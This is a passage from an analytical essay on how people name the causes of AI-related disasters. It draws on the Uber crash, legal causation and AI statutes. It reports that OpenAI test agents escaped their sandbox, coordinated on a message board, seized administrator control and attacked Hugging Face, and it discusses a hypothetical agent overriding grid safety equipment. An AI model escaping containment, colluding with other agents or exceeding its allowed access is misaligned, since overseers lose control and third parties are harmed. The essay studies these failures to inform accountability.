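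- **Over the next four seconds**, the software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time it changed its mind it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.
- **1.2 seconds before impact**, it recognised an emergency. Uber had programmed it to hold back from braking for one second in such cases, in case of a false alarm.
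- **0.2 seconds before impact**, it sounded an alarm and began to plan a gradual slowdown. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the collision.
- **0.02 seconds before impact**, the operator began to steer. She had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show.

The first commentators were therefore partly right. The car did detect something early, but its software never recognised a pedestrian.

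The NTSB also gives different reasons for the lack of automatic braking. Uber told investigators that it introduced the one-second delay because of false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for no reason. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was also off because, according to Uber and Volvo, its radar might interfere with Uber's and the car had no way to choose between braking commands from two systems. None of the NTSB's nineteen findings mentions competitors or the new chief executive.

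These reasons don't rule out commercial pressure. Repeated unnecessary braking would embarrass engineers in front of their chief executive, but it could also be dangerous. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. After Herzberg's death, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on which system should have priority, and nine months later it was testing with both systems active. The technical conflict therefore explains why the two systems could not run together in March 2018, but not why Uber tested on public roads before solving the problem. Competition may explain that, but an investigator would need evidence about how Uber's managers set their schedule to establish it.

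For several other factors, investigators had at least some evidence of what would have happened without them:

| If this had been different | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The operator had watched the road | She would have had 2 to 4 seconds in which to react and prevent the crash |
| Volvo's emergency braking had been on | No collision in 17 of 20 simulations, and an impact below 10 mph in the other three |
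| Uber had used its software of six months later | In a simulation, the car brakes over 4 seconds before the original impact and avoids her |
| Uber had been under less pressure | No estimate |

Volvo and Uber ran the simulations of their own systems, and Volvo's assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, a test by the British organisation Thatcham Research gave broadly similar results for Volvo's braking. The structural explanation has the weakest support of the four in this case, partly because researchers can recreate the crash in a laboratory with different brakes but not with a company under less pressure.

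### The probable cause

Congress requires the NTSB to determine the probable causes of accidents. In the Uber case, the board named one probable cause, "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment". It also listed three contributing factors at Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The board called these "all a consequence of" Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

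The format puts the operator first and Uber's safety culture at the end of a list of contributing factors, but the order is a poor guide to how much each factor mattered. The safety culture best explains the other factors, and the board found that it created conditions that contributed to the operator's distraction. She had driven the same route in autonomous mode 73 times, and her supervisor did not report having watched any video of her at work. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second employee from its cars, which let it run more of them.

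The theories of selection described above lead to different choices from the list. The operator broke a rule against using phones, and her inattention came shortly before the collision, so she is a natural choice for anyone looking for a departure from the normal. Anyone who wants to know where to intervene would choose differently, as the board did when it recommended remedies. Of its six recommendations, two went to the federal road-safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to the association of state vehicle agencies, one to Uber and none to operators.

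Ranking one cause above the others also makes it easy to mistake that cause for a finding of blame. The NTSB does not assign blame, and the law keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for damages. But someone who reads only the probable-cause sentence will learn that a woman was watching her phone but not that her employer rarely checked for this.

The board's own members seem to have found the format limiting. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", as Insurance Journal (2019) reported. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes him calling the conduct of both the operator and the software "symptoms of a deeper problem". The vice-chairman, Bruce Landsberg, added a statement that the crash was predictable and so "was not an accident", which is close to Krueger's objection to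 the word "accident".

IndustryWeek put safety culture in its headline rather than simply repeating the top entry, and so did CollisionWeek, in *NTSB Says ‘Inadequate Safety Culture’ Contributed to Uber Automated Test Vehicle Crash* (2019). Both are trade publications, whose readers might be expected to care about how companies manage safety. According to Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), most journalists had focused on the operator when evidence of her distraction first came out.

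### Failed constraints

Dobbe applies seven lessons to AI from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, the branch of engineering that deals with accidents in aircraft and other complex systems. One lesson is that a chain of events is a poor model of an accident. In her view, investigators who look for one tend to isolate technical faults and operators' mistakes, and to overlook problems in the wider system that, if fixed, could help prevent the next accident. A chain also has no natural beginning, because each event in it has earlier causes, so the "root cause" is often just the point where the investigator stopped.

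Leveson starts instead from constraints, limits a system must stay within to be safe. A constraint for the grid might be that no agent can override protective equipment without independent approval. To enforce it, engineers can build a cut-off, the electricity company can supervise its agent, and a regulator can require both. An accident happens when nobody enforces the constraint effectively, and the investigator's job is to find out why each control failed.

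Part of her method is to ask whether whoever controls a process is in a position to do so. A controller needs four things:

1. a goal, including the safety constraints
2. the ability to act on the process
3. feedback about what the process is doing
4. an accurate model of how it behaves

Uber's operator had been told to watch the road and could brake or steer at any time, but she had poor feedback, because the software gave no alert when it recognised the emergency and began its one-second delay. Her model of the car was probably wrong too, since after 73 uneventful trips she had good reason to expect it to cope. Watching television was still a serious breach of the rules, but a company that relies on a person to catch rare failures should expect her attention to wander. Dobbe uses the crash to illustrate Leveson's lesson that operator error is a product of the operator's environment.

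She also argues that systems tend to drift towards greater risk. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen found that defences are especially likely to decay when people are under pressure to cut costs. Uber's removal of the second employee fits this pattern. Each uneventful trip made the precaution look less necessary, although the trips may have been uneventful partly because of it.

A person who names competition as the cause selects an earlier link in the causal chain. Leveson instead treats competition as one of the pressures that controls have to withstand, and asks why they didn't. Dobbe's account of the Boeing 737 MAX, a passenger jet model that crashed twice, shows the difference. Competition drove Boeing to fit new engines to an old design, and the company bypassed checks on how they would affect the autopilot. But aviation is a competitive industry that is also known for its safety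 culture, so competition alone can't explain why one company skips a check and another doesn't. Dobbe looks for the explanation in Boeing's own culture and decisions.

Leveson's approach still involves some causal selection. A failed constraint is often an absence, and as with the unwatered plant, picking one out requires a view about who should have acted. Dobbe suggests drawing a system's boundary to include conditions its designers have some control over, and examining the surrounding institutions for the rest. This is close to Collingwood's rule that the cause, for a given person, is the condition that person can change. Leveson's version has the advantage of making investigators apply the rule to everyone with some control over the system, including the regulator and the company's managers, before they single anyone out.

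### Disasters with many small causes

Every disaster discussed so far has had an identifiable last step. Philosophers of existential risk have often assumed that the worst disasters would have one too. Toby Ord, for example, defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) adds a second possibility, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event sets off a collapse from which it can't recover. These disruptions, none of which would threaten civilisation alone, might include cyberattacks, mass surveillance, job losses and disinformation that destroys public trust.

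Her hypothesis still includes a trigger, but it may be a modest shock that a healthier society would have survived. This resembles the avalanche, except that people and AI systems have made the slope steeper over the years. The way the disruptions combine is structural, though some of them have other origins. Cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns are misuse, and a system that leaks private data may be malfunctioning.

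An invented example shows how badly the search for a single cause can fail here. Suppose a society has 100 units of resilience, each disruption removes 8, and the society collapses if a shock exceeds what is left. After ten disruptions it has 20 units, and a shock of 25 destroys it. Without any one of the ten, it would have had 28 and survived. Each disruption is as non-redundant as the shock, and Mackie's analysis treats them all alike.

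With an eleventh disruption, the society has 12 units left when the shock comes. If any one of the eleven had not happened, it would have had 20 units, and the shock would still have destroyed it. So each disruption fails the last of Mackie's four claims, because the other ten and the shock were sufficient without it. The shock satisfies that claim, because the society would not have collapsed without the shock. An investigator who tested the factors one at a time would name the shock as the only cause, though it mattered only because of the earlier damage.

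The investigator can avoid this mistake by treating the disruptions as a single factor, the loss of resilience. Without that loss, the society would have survived easily. Structural terms such as "erosion" or "competition" are useful because they can name something that made a difference even when none of its parts did individually.

A slower kind of disaster lacks even a trigger. Suppose that companies and governments hand one decision after another to AI systems, because those that keep people in charge fall behind, until people can no longer take the decisions back. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment, and it requires no attack, malfunction or sudden shock. There may be a moment after which recovery is impossible, but the decision handed over at that moment may be no more important than the thousands before it.

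A slow disaster without a trigger has no last step that could sensibly be named as its cause, which is a reason to look for causes that operate over a long period. The lack of a trigger doesn't show which causes those are. Competition looks like the obvious one only because the example assumes that institutions which keep people in charge fall behind. People might also give up making decisions because it is convenient, even without competitors.

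### How far back to go

If Uber's weak oversight was a cause of the operator's distraction, that oversight had causes too. Uber had no dedicated safety manager for its road tests. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, its engineers also worried that their unit, whose market prospects looked poor, would not survive. Investors helped shape that market, and the state of Arizona allowed Uber to test there. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes a state oversight committee that met only twice and thought that many other states' laws stifled innovation. One could then ask why Arizona's officials thought so.

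Zwetsloot and Dafoe give no rule for when to stop looking for earlier causes. Two tests would limit the search, though neither settles every case. The first is whether there is evidence that the earlier factor made a difference to the later one. The second is whether anybody could do something about the earlier factor. Uber's oversight of its operators passes both, because the company had cameras in its cars and rarely reviewed the recordings. The pressure from the chief executive may pass the second test, but the NTSB's findings provide no evidence that it passes the first. The invention of the car passes the first test but fails the second.

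Factors further back in the causal chain help explain more outcomes, but they explain less about each one. Self-driving companies were also competing on every day that Uber's cars didn't kill anyone. Competition could still have raised the risk on all those days, as a steep slope raises the risk of an avalanche even on days without one, but showing that it did requires evidence from more than one crash.

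### Whether anyone can change it

On Collingwood's rule, competition could be the cause for a parliament, or for several governments acting together, because they can change what companies gain by taking risks. "Competition caused the blackout" can still sound like a reason to do nothing, because no official can abolish competition. Competition would not be the cause for any single developer, because a developer that slows down alone only falls behind. Zwetsloot and Dafoe similarly say that unilateral action can't deal with many of the risks from AI, and that people have to coordinate changes in their behaviour.

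Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can do this through rules and liability. For example, the NTSB recommended requiring companies to report to the federal regulator on how they keep their tests safe, and having the regulator evaluate the reports. These reports were voluntary at the time, and only 16 companies had submitted one, although California alone had issued testing permits to 62. If every company must explain how it will keep its operators attentive, doing so puts none of them at a competitive disadvantage.

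Rules can also create incentives to take risks. California required companies to report each year how often their software handed control back to a person. Critics pointed out that a company could improve its figures by letting the software keep driving longer in doubtful situations. The NTSB compared lax Arizona with stricter California, but noted that no comprehensive study had examined whether state rules made testing safer. The comparison therefore could not show that California's rules would have saved Herzberg.

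The obstacle is greater between countries because no authority stands above them. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons if its adversaries did and the weapons' speed gave them an advantage. Zwetsloot and Dafoe answer that rivals have sometimes cooperated against shared dangers, as in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. How far that success carries over to AI depends on whether governments can detect and punish cheating, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe list as one of the conditions for any such agreement.

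### When the label does not fit

Some disasters have little to do with structure. Suppose the developer in the grid case had no rivals and regulators had given it all the time it wanted, but a manager skipped the test to go on holiday. Calling the blackout structural would then direct attention to a market that played no part in it. The same goes for a lone attacker who blackmails a city out of spite, although structural factors may still explain why the grid was so easy for him to attack.

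In many other cases the label fits, but so do the others, because the explanation is often a mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives. Nobody at Uber wished Herzberg any harm, but the person in charge of safety lacked experience in managing it, the operator knowingly broke a rule, and the company stood to gain from running more cars with fewer people. One could call the crash structural if it was "mostly" due to incentives, but it is unclear how to measure that. If each factor was necessary for the crash, no factor has its own share of it to compare with the others.

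It is therefore more useful to compare how much each measure would reduce the risk than to ask what percentage of AI disasters would be structural. The earlier comparison of retraining, testing and a cut-off is an example. Several measures can each prevent the same blackout, so their effects need not add up to 100%.

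## Naming the people and companies that decided as the cause

In the grid case, competition led to the blackout only because a manager at the developer agreed to skip the test. Somebody at the electricity company also connected the agent to a grid that had no independent cut-off. People who name decisions like these as the cause can accept that the agent misbehaved and that the market rewarded haste, but they add that somebody could have refused.

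### The case for naming a decision

An AI system can do harm only after people have built it, released it and given it something to control. If any of them refuses, that system does no harm. This holds even if, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, no developer could make a very capable system safe.

The prospect of blame also affects what people decide. A manager who expects to be blamed for skipping a test has a motive to run it, whereas nobody can deter a market, and an agent has no money to lose. The people who decide also often know about the danger. The developer in the grid case had a test because it expected some agents to fail.

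Every disaster follows from many decisions. An engineer chose the training data, a director hired the manager, and a customer signed the contract. Anyone who wants to name a decision as the cause needs a way to choose among them, and Hart and Honoré proposed one.

### Where tracing back stops

Hart and Honoré thought that people respond to choice as well as abnormality when they select a cause. Summers reports that Hart and Honoré singled out voluntary acts by people who meant to produce the outcome that followed. When we trace a disaster back through earlier events, we stop at such an act.

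Lipton repeats an example from Hart and Honoré. A man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. The flames are about to go out when a second man, acting independently, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Both acts were necessary for the forest to burn down, but Hart and Honoré say that only the second man caused the fire. A voluntary act can be singled out as the cause in this way even if it was natural and probable, so the rule is not just a special case of singling out abnormal conditions.

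An act can still count as a cause of a harm when someone else's later act brings the harm about. If you leave your car unlocked overnight in New York City and a thief takes it, your carelessness is still a cause of the loss. As Lipton reconstructs the rule, a later voluntary act stops an earlier act from counting as a cause if the later person meant to exploit the situation the earlier act created. The exception is an opportunity that people are known to exploit often, such as the unlocked car.

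Hart and Honoré had another rule for coincidences. If somebody knocks a man down and a falling tree then happens to kill him, the attacker caused the man's bruises but not his death. But someone who lights a fire knowing that a hurricane is due in an hour causes the damage that the fire and wind do together.

Under these rules, if criminals attack the grid, we name them as the cause because they intend the blackout, and we do not trace it further back to the company that left the grid without a cut-off. If such attacks are common, though, the missing cut-off resembles the unlocked car, and the company's decision also counts as a cause.

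The rules help much less with the skipped test. The manager acted freely and knew that nobody had tested the agent, but he did not intend a blackout. His decision can count as a cause, but it doesn't prevent earlier events from counting as causes. The rival's release was also a voluntary act. The manager hurried because of it, so the two events were not a coincidence, and he did not exploit it to cause a blackout. On Lipton's reconstruction, the rival's release is therefore a cause too.

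Most people would hesitate to say that a company caused a catastrophe by giving a competitor a reason to hurry. Hart and Honoré discussed dealings between people as a separate causal notion, and this case may belong there. Even so, their rule against tracing a cause back past a deliberate act, such as pouring petrol on a fire, does not apply to a manager's carelessness. If Krueger is right that almost nobody wants a catastrophe, most of the decisions that matter will be careless.

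### Whether an agent can break the chain

The agent overrode the protective equipment after the manager had skipped the test. If the override was a free, deliberate and informed act, the developer could argue that we should trace the cause back no further than the override.

Hart and Honoré wrote about human acts, but one could extend their rule to an AI agent, since an agent can form a plan and have accurate information about the grid. It is harder to say whether the agent acted freely, because the developer trained it and the electricity company set its target. But even if the rule covers agents and this one acted freely, the developer's argument fails, because the agent was trying to meet its target and, like the manager, did not intend a blackout.

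An agent that wanted a blackout and used the missing cut-off to cause one would be closer to the man with the petrol. The exception for unlocked cars could then apply to its developer, because a developer that knows one agent in ten breaks its instructions has left an opening that it knows agents use.

The developer does little better by comparing the override to the falling tree. The tree fell independently of the punch, but the agent behaved as it did partly because of the developer's training. The comparison would fit only if the fault was so rare and unexpected that releasing an agent with it was purely bad luck.

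California has settled part of this question by statute. Assembly Bill 316, which the governor signed in October 2025, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone. In a civil case, these defendants may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell (2025), in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, quotes the bill's author on cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. According to Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense*, a legal commentary, some developers had already tried to use this defence. (Critics have similarly complained that talk of rogue agents shields OpenAI from blame for the Hugging Face intrusion.)

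Under FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In the grid case, the families of the dead could sue both the developer, which made the agent, and the electricity company, which used it. Neither could avoid paying by blaming the agent. But the developer could point to the missing cut-off and the electricity company to the skipped test, and the statute has no rule for choosing between them.

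### Cause, responsibility and liability

Assembly Bill 316 is compatible with the view that an AI system can cause harm. A jury could believe that the agent caused the blackout and still order the developer to pay, because causing harm, being responsible for it and being liable for it are different.

Lipton separates responsibility from causation with a case in which someone negligently leaves a lift shaft open and unguarded. A lad pretending to be the lift operator invites a man to step in, knowing that the lift isn't there, and the man does so and is injured. The person who left the shaft open was not liable. Lipton accepts that we would certainly blame the lad and might not hold that person responsible, but he thinks we might still call the open shaft a cause of the injury. If so, Hart and Honoré's rule may be a better guide to who should answer for a harm than to what caused it.

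Causation, blame and liability are also distinct in the grid case. An engineer who took every reasonable care in training the agent contributed to the blackout but is not to blame for it. A manager at another developer who skipped the same test is to blame for taking the risk, even though no blackout happened to follow. And if a law makes companies pay for harm from their products without proof of fault, even a careful developer can be liable.

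Accountability is different again. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka, 2021) compares several definitions, including one by the political scientist Lindberg. Under this definition, someone with power over an area must explain their decisions to somebody else, who can punish them for failing to explain. Lindberg distinguishes this from punishment for the decisions themselves or their effects. A developer could therefore fail to account for a skipped test even if its agent never hurt anyone.

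Naming a company can also leave it unclear who decided. In the grid case, an engineer may have asked for more time, a director may have refused to move the release date, and the manager may have waived the test to meet it. Kacianka describes a scheme that organisations use to assign such roles, in which several people may share the work on a task but only one answers for it. If a developer assigns these roles before a release, it is easier to find someone who must explain the decision, though that person may not be the one who influenced it most.

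### Whether blame comes first

People may first decide whom to blame, and only then call that person the cause. The psychologist Mark Alicke tested this in *Culpable Causation* (1992), using a story about a driver who speeds home and hits another car. In one version he is hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and in another to hide a vial of cocaine. Participants were more likely to name the driver as the main cause of the accident when he was hurrying to hide cocaine, although he drove the same way in both versions.

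Another explanation is that broken norms influence judgements of both cause and blame. Hiding drugs is wrong, so people may find it easier to imagine the driver not making the journey and the crash not happening. Alicke's story fits both explanations. The motion-detector experiment by Icard and colleagues is evidence that blame is not the whole explanation, though blame may still have some influence.

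An unpopular developer may look like more of a cause than a popular one that skipped the same test. An inquiry can guard against this by first finding out what the test would have caught, and only then hearing why a manager skipped it.

People may also blame humans and machines unevenly. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, asked people about fatal crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

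The Uber crash had this structure. Both the operator and the software failed, and most journalists at first focused on the operator. In the grid case, the human mistake happened weeks earlier in an office, and people may judge it differently from a driver's mistake at the wheel.

### How courts test for a cause

Courts usually decide causation in two stages. As Summers explains, they first ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's wrongful conduct. They then ask whether an intervening event, such as someone else's act, removes the defendant's liability. British judges often say they decide the second stage by common sense. In 1953 Lord Reid called any logical or scientific theory of causation "quite irrelevant" to it.

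Stapleton calls such appeals to common sense "an empty slogan". She and others think these decisions really depend on policy, such as the purpose of the legal rule. Summers replies that judges may be following the principles that guide ordinary causal judgements, and he argues that experiments support abnormality and choice as two of these principles.

Four ideas come up often in these cases, and the skipped test in the grid case illustrates each of them:

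- **But-for cause** means that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. The skipped test qualifies, because the test would have kept the agent off the grid. The idea fails when two causes are each enough, as when two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have burned down.
- **A substantial factor** is, roughly, conduct that contributed to the harm in more than a trivial way. Each of the two fires can qualify. So can the skipped test, though the phrase leaves it unclear how large a contribution has to be.
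- **Foreseeability** concerns whether the defendant could reasonably have expected this sort of harm. A developer that knows one agent in ten breaks its instructions could have expected trouble on a power grid.
- **An intervening actor** is someone whose later act may break the link between the defendant and the harm. The electricity company connected the agent after the developer skipped the test, but that was what the developer had sold it the agent to do.

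### What three statutes pick out

Legislatures can decide in advance which contributions will count. California did so in SB 53, a 2025 law about frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) concerns any "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model, or its use or release, will "materially contribute" to a catastrophe. The catastrophe must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

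1. give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
2. act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
3. evade the control of its developer or user

SB 53 does not define "materially contribute", but the phrase does not require the developer to be the only or main cause. The missing cut-off would therefore not excuse the developer in the grid case. The law instead selects among causes by covering only developers of frontier models, which leaves out the electricity company's decision. Its requirement of a single incident would also seem to exclude much of the slow damage in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis.

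An early New York State Senate draft of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have counted harm by an "intervening human actor" as the developer's only if the developer had made it "substantially easier or more likely". The first version to pass, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), set a stricter test. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct had to be foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and reasonable precautions had to have been able to prevent or reduce the harm.

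Suppose a developer's release doubles the yearly chance that criminals will use an AI agent to attack the city's grid, from 1% to 2%. The release makes an attack substantially more likely, so the early draft would cover it. But an attack with a 2% chance of happening is hardly a probable consequence of the release, so the version that passed would probably not cover it.

New York replaced that version with a bill that became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the new law's definition of catastrophic risk as identical to California's, without the wording on probable consequences and substantial factors. The new text (New York State Senate, 2026) still lets a large developer argue that another "person, entity, or factor" may be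 responsible.

Human choices also affect whether an event meets the shared definition. If criminals leave an agent to attack the grid on its own, the attack fits the second category, which covers cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight. If they direct the agent closely, the same attack falls outside that category and probably outside the other two.

The EU's AI Act instead defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, including death and the serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains this causal link mainly as a but-for test. An incident is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Because of the words "in its concrete form", an incident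 that blacks out a city still counts as a cause even if criminals would have blacked out the city an hour later, since theirs would have been a different blackout.

An AI system can indirectly cause harm even when a human decision comes between the system and the harm. One of the Commission's examples is an AI system that misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. But the draft excludes incidents that result from users' unexpected errors or from wrong and unexpected use.

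To apply the three laws to the grid case, suppose 60 people died, the agent was a frontier model, and the EU classed it as a high-risk system.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to contribute | The developer's work on the model, or its use or release | The same | The system's incident or malfunction |
| Causal wording | "materially contribute" | "materially contribute" | "directly or indirectly leads to" |
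| What this picks out in the grid case | The release of the untested agent | The same | The agent's override |
| Time to report | 15 days | 72 hours | 10 days for a death |

The two American laws cover something the developer did, while the European definition covers something that went wrong with the system, but all three require the developer to report it.

The grid case fits SB 53 imperfectly. The agent arguably evaded its user's control by overriding equipment against its instructions, but the law does not define how disobeying an instruction differs from evading control. The second category is harder to apply, because the agent did not set out to kill anyone and the listed crimes do not include reckless killing. New York's first version would have fitted better, because it covered crimes of recklessness and gross negligence.

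In the EU, the deaths would make the incident reportable. The blackout would shorten the reporting deadline to two days only if it was irreversible. Losing a substation that takes years to replace would count as irreversible, but a few days without power would not. Protective equipment exists partly to prevent that kind of damage to substations.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act penalise large developers for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of their own published safety frameworks, but do not make them pay for the deaths. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the developer promised the test in its framework, either state could penalise it for skipping the test without proving that this caused any harm. This is close to accountability in Lindberg's sense.

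A developer also can't quietly remove the promise beforehand, because it must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The first version of New York's law also prohibited large developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law has no such ban.

### What a search for culprits can hide

Looking for someone to blame can get in the way of finding out what happened. Kacianka observes that people often get the blame when complex systems fail, and that what is called "pilot error" is often a complex interplay between pilots and machines. In the grid case, investigators may stop once they find the manager who waived the test. They would then never learn why the agent treated protective equipment as an obstacle, and other companies would keep using similar agents.

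The prospect of blame also gives people a reason to keep quiet. An engineer who sees an agent nearly override a safety device may not report it if doing so could end her career. How much this deters her depends on how likely she thinks punishment is and who will read the report.

The statutes deal with part of the problem. California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records laws and publish only anonymised summaries. California also protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger. In the EU, a provider must inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect later study of an incident's causes.

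These protections are incomplete. New York's oversight office must consider passing incident reports to the attorney general, who can sue the developer. The European Commission wants incident reporting to give early warning and to establish accountability, so a provider that reports frankly may supply evidence against itself. Confidentiality can also hurt other companies, which may need the technical details that an anonymised summary leaves out.

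Hart and Honoré distinguished explaining an event from attributing it to someone, and institutions can separate these tasks too. The NTSB investigates how a crash happened and leaves the courts to decide who should pay. A similar body for AI incidents could study the agent's behaviour without having to decide whether the manager deserved punishment.

Defenders of naming decisions reply that the law can act only on decisions. No court can fine an AI agent or order a market to slow down. Even a rule about a technical cause has to tell somebody what to do, such as run a test or install a cut-off. This is a good reason to write laws about decisions, but a weaker reason to call a decision *the* cause of a disaster. A legislature can require a cut-off because it would stop a misaligned agent, whether the last blackout began with a manager's choice or with a fault nobody could have foreseen.

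## How the causes of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident were named

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion was serious but not a catastrophe. People soon disagreed about its cause, much as they might about the cause of the blackout in the grid case. Some blamed the agents, and others blamed weak barriers, managers' decisions or competition.

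On 26 August, OpenAI published a detailed report, and so did three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, organisations that study risks from AI systems. The researchers' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

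### From the first warning to the shutdown

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. The dates below are OpenAI's, and METR's account matches them for the period it covers, 26 June to 13 July.

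- **26 May:** Agents in training got onto the internet without permission. They had been leaving each other messages on a shared internal service for two weeks. Around this time an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **4–5 July:** The agents' activity brought down the shared service, and staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it.
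- **5–7 July:** OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the gaps it had found and restarted its cyber evaluations.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.
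- **19–21 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July it found evidence that its agents were involved and stopped ExploitGym, and the next day it told the public.
- **23–29 July:** OpenAI shut down the research model and its relatives, and found the last running copy on 29 July.

Some secondary accounts contain errors that affect the blame. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists under 27 June an exchange of over 70,000 messages among about 1,200 agents. Wijk and colleagues' count of those messages covers 8 to 13 July, and the board they were posted on did not exist in June. The wrong date makes the staff who let the June run continue appear to have ignored far more than they could have seen. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* errs in OpenAI's favour by reporting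 that the company disallowed the agents' internet access after noticing it in May. OpenAI says the access was already against its rules, and describes no response at the time.

### Five days without a culprit

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts that when Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it knew that an autonomous agent had carried it out but not which model the agent used. The company reported the attack to law enforcement. A criminal using a powerful agent would have explained everything the company had seen on its servers, and in that case the incident would have been misuse.

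OpenAI's announcement made that explanation untenable. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" at OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Misuse was a possible cause that turned out not to have occurred, like the criminal attack in the grid case.

### The broken barrier

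OpenAI at first presented the incident mainly as a security problem. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident", as Common Dreams reported, and the company said it expected more such incidents as models became better at hacking. Engadget later attributed the incident to "a failure of safeguards" and said it was not a sign that rogue agents were about to take over. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, treats it as a problem of controlling and containing AI systems.

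As this view holds, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face if the test environment had contained them, whatever they were trying to do. It is less clear what would have contained them. OpenAI closed every gap it knew about on 5 and 6 July, but agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, through a flaw that nobody had known about. Another repair of the same kind might also have failed. OpenAI's remedy is therefore several independent barriers, so that agents that get past one still face the rest.

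Hugging Face's own systems had weaknesses too, and some of its users had been careless with their credentials. The break-in depended on these conditions as much as on the gap at OpenAI. But many companies have such weaknesses, and Hugging Face had no reason to expect an attack from a laboratory's test. Anyone who thinks of a cause as a departure from the normal will therefore treat the weaknesses and the carelessness as background conditions.

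### The agents' strategies

By late August OpenAI was also describing the incident as misalignment. In a blog post published with its report, OpenAI said that the models had taken actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The report traces the behaviour to three conditions that came together:

1. Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible.
2. The agents kept working for a very long time instead of giving up.
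3. Messages from other agents drew them away from their own tasks.

This is close to one of Mackie's groups of conditions, and OpenAI offers some evidence for each condition. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. As for the messages, Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack once it began.

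Agents that kept to their task would have stayed inside even a leaky environment. OpenAI tested something close to this after the incident by giving models the same software and standing instructions that its customers' models have. The instructions tell models to stay within bounds. OpenAI found that with this setup, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. It calls some of these results preliminary, and nobody outside the company has reported repeating them.

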